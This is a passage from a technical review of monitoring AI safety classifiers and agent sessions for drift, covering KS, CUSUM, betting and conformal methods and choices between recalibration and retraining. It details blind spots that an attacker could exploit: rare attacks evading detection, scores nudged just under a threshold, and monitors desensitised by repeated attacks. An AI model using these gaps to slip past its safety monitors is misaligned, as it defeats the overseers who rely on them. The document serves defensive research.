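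The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window lengths, with 20 repetitions of each combination. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a new collection. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), with an average delay of about 40 prompts for the shorter window. It eventually sounded an alarm in every run, but in the other 106 it either did so too early or also sounded one on a matching stream without a change.

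The new prompts in these runs were mostly harmful, so almost all the traffic changed from harmless to harmful at once. Real attacks are usually a tiny share of traffic, and a new attack that makes up 0.1% of inputs can change the KS statistic by at most 0.001. In a simulation by Leong, the KS monitor detected at least 80% of changes only once the new material reached 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a test that accumulates small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4% of traffic, after about 930 inputs. However, his results conflict on whether CUSUM keeps false alarms under control when harmless traffic is varied.

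The KS monitor also reacts to harmless changes. When the harmless traffic included creative writing, code and multi-turn conversations, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic reduced the share to 2.6%. Leong ran this test on only one of the classifiers.

Leong's monitor detects only changes in scores, which can occur without a loss of accuracy. For instance, the scores change when a wave of familiar attacks arrives, even if the classifier catches them all. Accuracy can also fall while the scores stay the same. If an operator bans something that the classifier confidently passes, every verdict on it becomes wrong, but the scores don't change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, makes the same two points about changes in inputs. It found only two sources that monitor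 changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers.

Some monitors are designed to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier with a probability distribution over many possible versions of its last layer. Their monitor samples versions and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main classifier. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with held-out data from before deployment. Harmless changes don't trigger the alarm if the versions still agree. But the method's guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and it can't detect an attack that every version confidently classifies as safe.

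Sandoval and Topcu instead use a few labels in advance to train small probes on Llama Guard 3's internal activations. The probes estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and a monitor tracks how often that estimate is high. They added content from ten harm categories, one at a time, that the probes had not seen in training. The monitor detected the new content in all 100 runs, but only once that content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. A KS monitor on scores also detected all ten categories, at 13.4%. On 90 streams without new content, the KS monitor raised no alarms and the probe monitor raised 14. None of these monitors has been shown to detect an attack that makes up one input in 10,000.

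### Tests that never stop

A test with a small chance of a false alarm will eventually raise one if it runs often enough. If the chance is 1% a day and the days are independent, the operator has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm within 69 days and a 97% chance within a year. Leong's threshold controls false alarms over streams of up to 500 inputs, which a classifier handling a million inputs a day receives in under a minute.

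A betting test avoids this problem. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, on every audited input, that the disagreement rate is above a tolerated level ε₀. Let x be 1 if student and teacher disagree and 0 if they agree. The stake is multiplied each time by

1 + λ(x − ε₀),

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before x is known. As long as the true rate is at most ε₀, whatever has happened before, the stake can't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. To see why, suppose the operator stops as soon as the stake reaches 1/α. The average stake is still at most 1, which would be impossible if more than a share α of such tests had reached 1/α.

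With ε₀ = 0.5% and λ = 1.005, each disagreement doubles the stake and each agreement reduces it by about 0.5%. If the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If the true rate is 1% from the start, the alarm takes about 1,500 to 1,900 audited inputs to sound, on average.

A long period with a low error rate delays the alarm, though. After 10,000 audits at an error rate of 0.5%, the stake has typically shrunk to about two ten-millionths. If the rate then doubles, it takes about 8,000 more audits just to bring the stake back to 1. An operator can avoid this by starting a new test every month, but each test must have its own share of the total false-alarm allowance.

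The guarantee also requires a known ε₀. In Leong's simulations with streams of 500 scores, a betting test raised false alarms in 0.0–0.8% of streams when its reference was the true average, and in 1.0–4.5% when the reference was estimated from 500 scores. An audit avoids this problem if the operator sets ε₀ as a policy instead of estimating it. Betting tests can also be slower than other monitors. With the same reference data, Leong's took an average of 36 inputs to detect a sudden change, compared with 28 for the KS monitor.

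Zhang, Cai and colleagues apply a related continuous test to their estimate of the error rate. In one experiment, a question-answering language model began to receive harder questions, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The test, which also used machine labels, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a method that used only correct labels. Each step provided one correct label, so the test needed about 30 fewer correct labels. More accurate labelling models led to earlier alarms. The test allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a system whose alarms people have to respond to.

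The alarm responds to the average error rate since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a recent increase. Suppose the error rate is 0.5% for a year and then doubles, and the operator tolerates a rise of 0.25 percentage points. The average doesn't exceed 0.75% until another year has passed. Restarting the average regularly would shorten this delay.

### Conformal methods under drift

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. In its simplest form, conformal prediction gives each input a set of plausible verdicts. For each labelled example, the operator computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct verdict, then sets the cut-off at the value that about 90% of the examples don't exceed. A verdict on a new input enters the set if 1 minus its probability doesn't exceed the cut-off. If new inputs come from the same source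 as the examples, the set contains the correct verdict at least 90% of the time. The system abstains if the set contains both verdicts or neither.

The guarantee no longer holds when traffic changes. A standard remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. For three of his four safety classifiers, this simple classifier separated the two perfectly. All 300 old examples then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3's sets contained the correct verdict 17.5% of the time before reweighting and 19% after.

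The usual check, effective sample size, doesn't detect this failure. It is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, which is highest when all weights are equal, as they were here, so it came out at 300 out of 300. The likely cause is that each embedding contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so a classifier with only a few hundred examples can separate almost any two groups. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share of sets with the correct verdict from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 on a collection of jailbreaks, and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 numbers, both failed again. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test mixed a change in wording with a change in the correct labels. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained, and a system can easily avoid errors by abstaining.

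Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply a related method, conformal risk control, to whole agent sessions. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the session's score is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

The system accepts a session if S is at most λ, and otherwise intervenes, for example by asking a person. For each candidate λ, the operator counts how many failed sessions the rule would have accepted among n past sessions, then picks the largest λ for which

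(accepted failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the next session is an accepted failure is then at most α, up to a small error from testing only some values of λ. This requires the sessions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within a session may depend on each other in any way, so the method allows for feedback as long as past and future sessions run under the same conditions. A target of α = 0.5% requires at least 199 past sessions, with no accepted failures among them. Long sessions also get high scores even when every step scores low. For example, 200 steps that each score 0.005 give a session score of 0.63.

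To allow for drift, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past sessions that resemble current ones. The guarantee becomes

accepted failure rate ≤ α + L × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between current sessions and the reweighted past ones. The constant L limits how much the accepted failure rate can change per unit of distance. The operator must also lower the target used to choose λ by √(log(m/δ)/(2n_eff)), where m is the number of candidate thresholds, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and n_eff is the effective sample size. With m = 100, δ = 5% and α = 0.5%, this correction uses up the entire target unless n_eff is above about 152,000.

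### Testing the Lipschitz assumption on yes-or-no outcomes

The limit L applies to averages, so yes-or-no outcomes don't automatically violate it. It can hold if the probability of an accepted failure changes gradually with the features used to compare sessions. But acceptance, like a verdict, changes abruptly at a threshold, λ. Suppose the session score is one of those features, and attackers who make up 1% of sessions lower their scores by 0.002, from just above λ to just below it. The traffic moves by a distance of 0.00002 and accepted failures rise by one percentage point, so L must be at least 500.

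Estimating L from outcomes is also difficult. The paper suggests taking pairs of past sessions, calculating a slope for each pair (the difference in outcome divided by the distance between the sessions), and using the 90th or 95th percentile of the slopes. If only 0.5% of sessions fail, about 99% of pairs have the same outcome and a slope of zero. Both percentiles are then zero, and the bound wrongly implies that drift is harmless. Using the largest slope instead can make the estimate enormous, because two nearly identical sessions can have different outcomes.

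In their test, Opoku and Banahene compared average failure rates between windows of 60 sessions, leaving out pairs of windows that were very close together, and got an L of 0.246. Averaging smooths out the jump, but with a failure rate of 0.5%, about three in four windows would contain no failures. They also approximated W by the distance between average features, which never exceeds the true distance and may be much smaller.

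Even with these favourable estimates, the median margin for drift and sampling error was 0.675, compared with a target of 0.08. Added together, the margin and the target would allow accepted failures in about three quarters of sessions. The measured rate of accepted failures was only 0.3%, but the system intervened in 97.7% of sessions. The paper describes the margin as a warning score, not a certificate.

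*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) chooses a release threshold without measuring how far the traffic has moved. It runs a separate betting test for each of 15 candidate thresholds, using the results of an automatic checker, and deploys the most permissive threshold that has enough evidence of safety. When labels are scarce, the system releases nothing, whereas an alarm would stay silent. The guarantee holds at every moment, with a margin that shrinks as the system releases more outputs. Many earlier methods control only the long-run average, so good months can offset a bad one.

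The method still assumes that risk rises with the threshold and that the set of safe thresholds stays fairly stable within each period. It also needs a checker, and if the teacher is the checker, the method certifies agreement with the teacher, not safety. The time to certify a threshold grows with the inverse square of the gap between its error rate and the permitted rate, so certification takes about four times as long when the gap is half as large.

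### Choosing a remedy

Once an audit confirms that errors have increased, the right remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause | Recalibrating the threshold | Retraining on teacher labels for deployed inputs | Replacing the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| More decisions at a constant error rate | Trades false alarms for misses | Helps if the student can still learn from more data | Helps if the new student is more accurate |
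| Feedback from earlier verdicts | Can make wrong blocks rarer, but doesn't teach recovery | Helps, since the inputs come from sessions the student ran | Helps only with suitable training data |
| All scores shift together | Usually enough | Works, but costs more | Rarely necessary |
| A new kind of attack | Helps only if attacks still score higher than harmless inputs | Helps if the teacher recognises the attack | Needs a better teacher or other labels |
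| A new policy | Rarely helps | Helps if the teacher follows the new policy | Needs labels under the new policy |
| Mistakes passed on through self-labelling | Doesn't remove them | Replaces the faulty labels | Doesn't help if the old labels remain |

Recalibration needs the least data, and it suits probes whose scores have all shifted after a model update. To set a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the operator needs about 15,000 harmless inputs. Since harmful inputs are rare, the operator can often use ordinary traffic. But the operator shouldn't keep adjusting the threshold to hold the flag rate constant, because if attacks rose to 1% of traffic, a classifier that flagged only 0.1% of inputs would miss at least nine attacks in ten.

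An operator who needs more than recalibration but less than full retraining can add a correction layer. The probes that Sandoval and Topcu trained can also reverse a classifier's verdict when it is probably wrong. In 100 simulated episodes of drift, they retrained only the probes, using labels from a language model that applied a written policy. Their standard for success required performance close to the level before the drift. They met it in 79 episodes, using a median of 600 labels, and in 87 when they allowed more labels. The retrained probes caught more harmful content than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 episodes, though some of the other 35 may not have needed repair.

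The correction layer can also handle some policy changes. The researchers added a rule against replies that agree to help with a harmful request but contain no harmful content. On one dataset, two classifiers that weren't trained on this rule had detection rates about 12 percentage points lower for its violations than for other violations. With the correction layer, the gap was under 2 points.

In 13 episodes, no number of available labels was enough. In one of these, retraining the classifier itself on 480 examples helped it catch 6.3 points more harmful content, but in four of five runs it also raised too many false alarms. After the probes were refitted with 300 new labels, all five runs met the standard on a larger test set, so retraining doesn't remove the need to recalibrate.

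Repairs can also make the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new attack to the reference traffic that the monitor treats as normal. When they introduced several attacks in succession, two of the five sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so many earlier attacks. Random audits would continue in such a case because they don't depend on an alarm.

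Retraining the student on teacher labels for deployed inputs works like DAgger, because those inputs arose while the student was in control. If the audit oversampled high-scoring inputs, the operator has to weight the examples to correct for this, or the new student will greatly overestimate how common harm is. The operator also needs to hold some audited inputs out of training for the next test.

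Replacing the student makes sense if it still often disagrees with the teacher after retraining on plenty of teacher labels from current traffic. Persistent disagreement suggests that the student is too small or lacks information the teacher has, such as the rest of the conversation. If the two rarely disagree but human labels reveal many errors, the teacher is the problem, and a larger student would only copy its mistakes more closely.

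Comparing an old student with its replacement takes few human labels, because reviewers only need to label the inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose the students disagree on 500 of 100,000 inputs, and reviewers find that the new one is right on 300 of these. Its error rate is then 0.1 percentage points lower than the old one's, regardless of how many errors they share.
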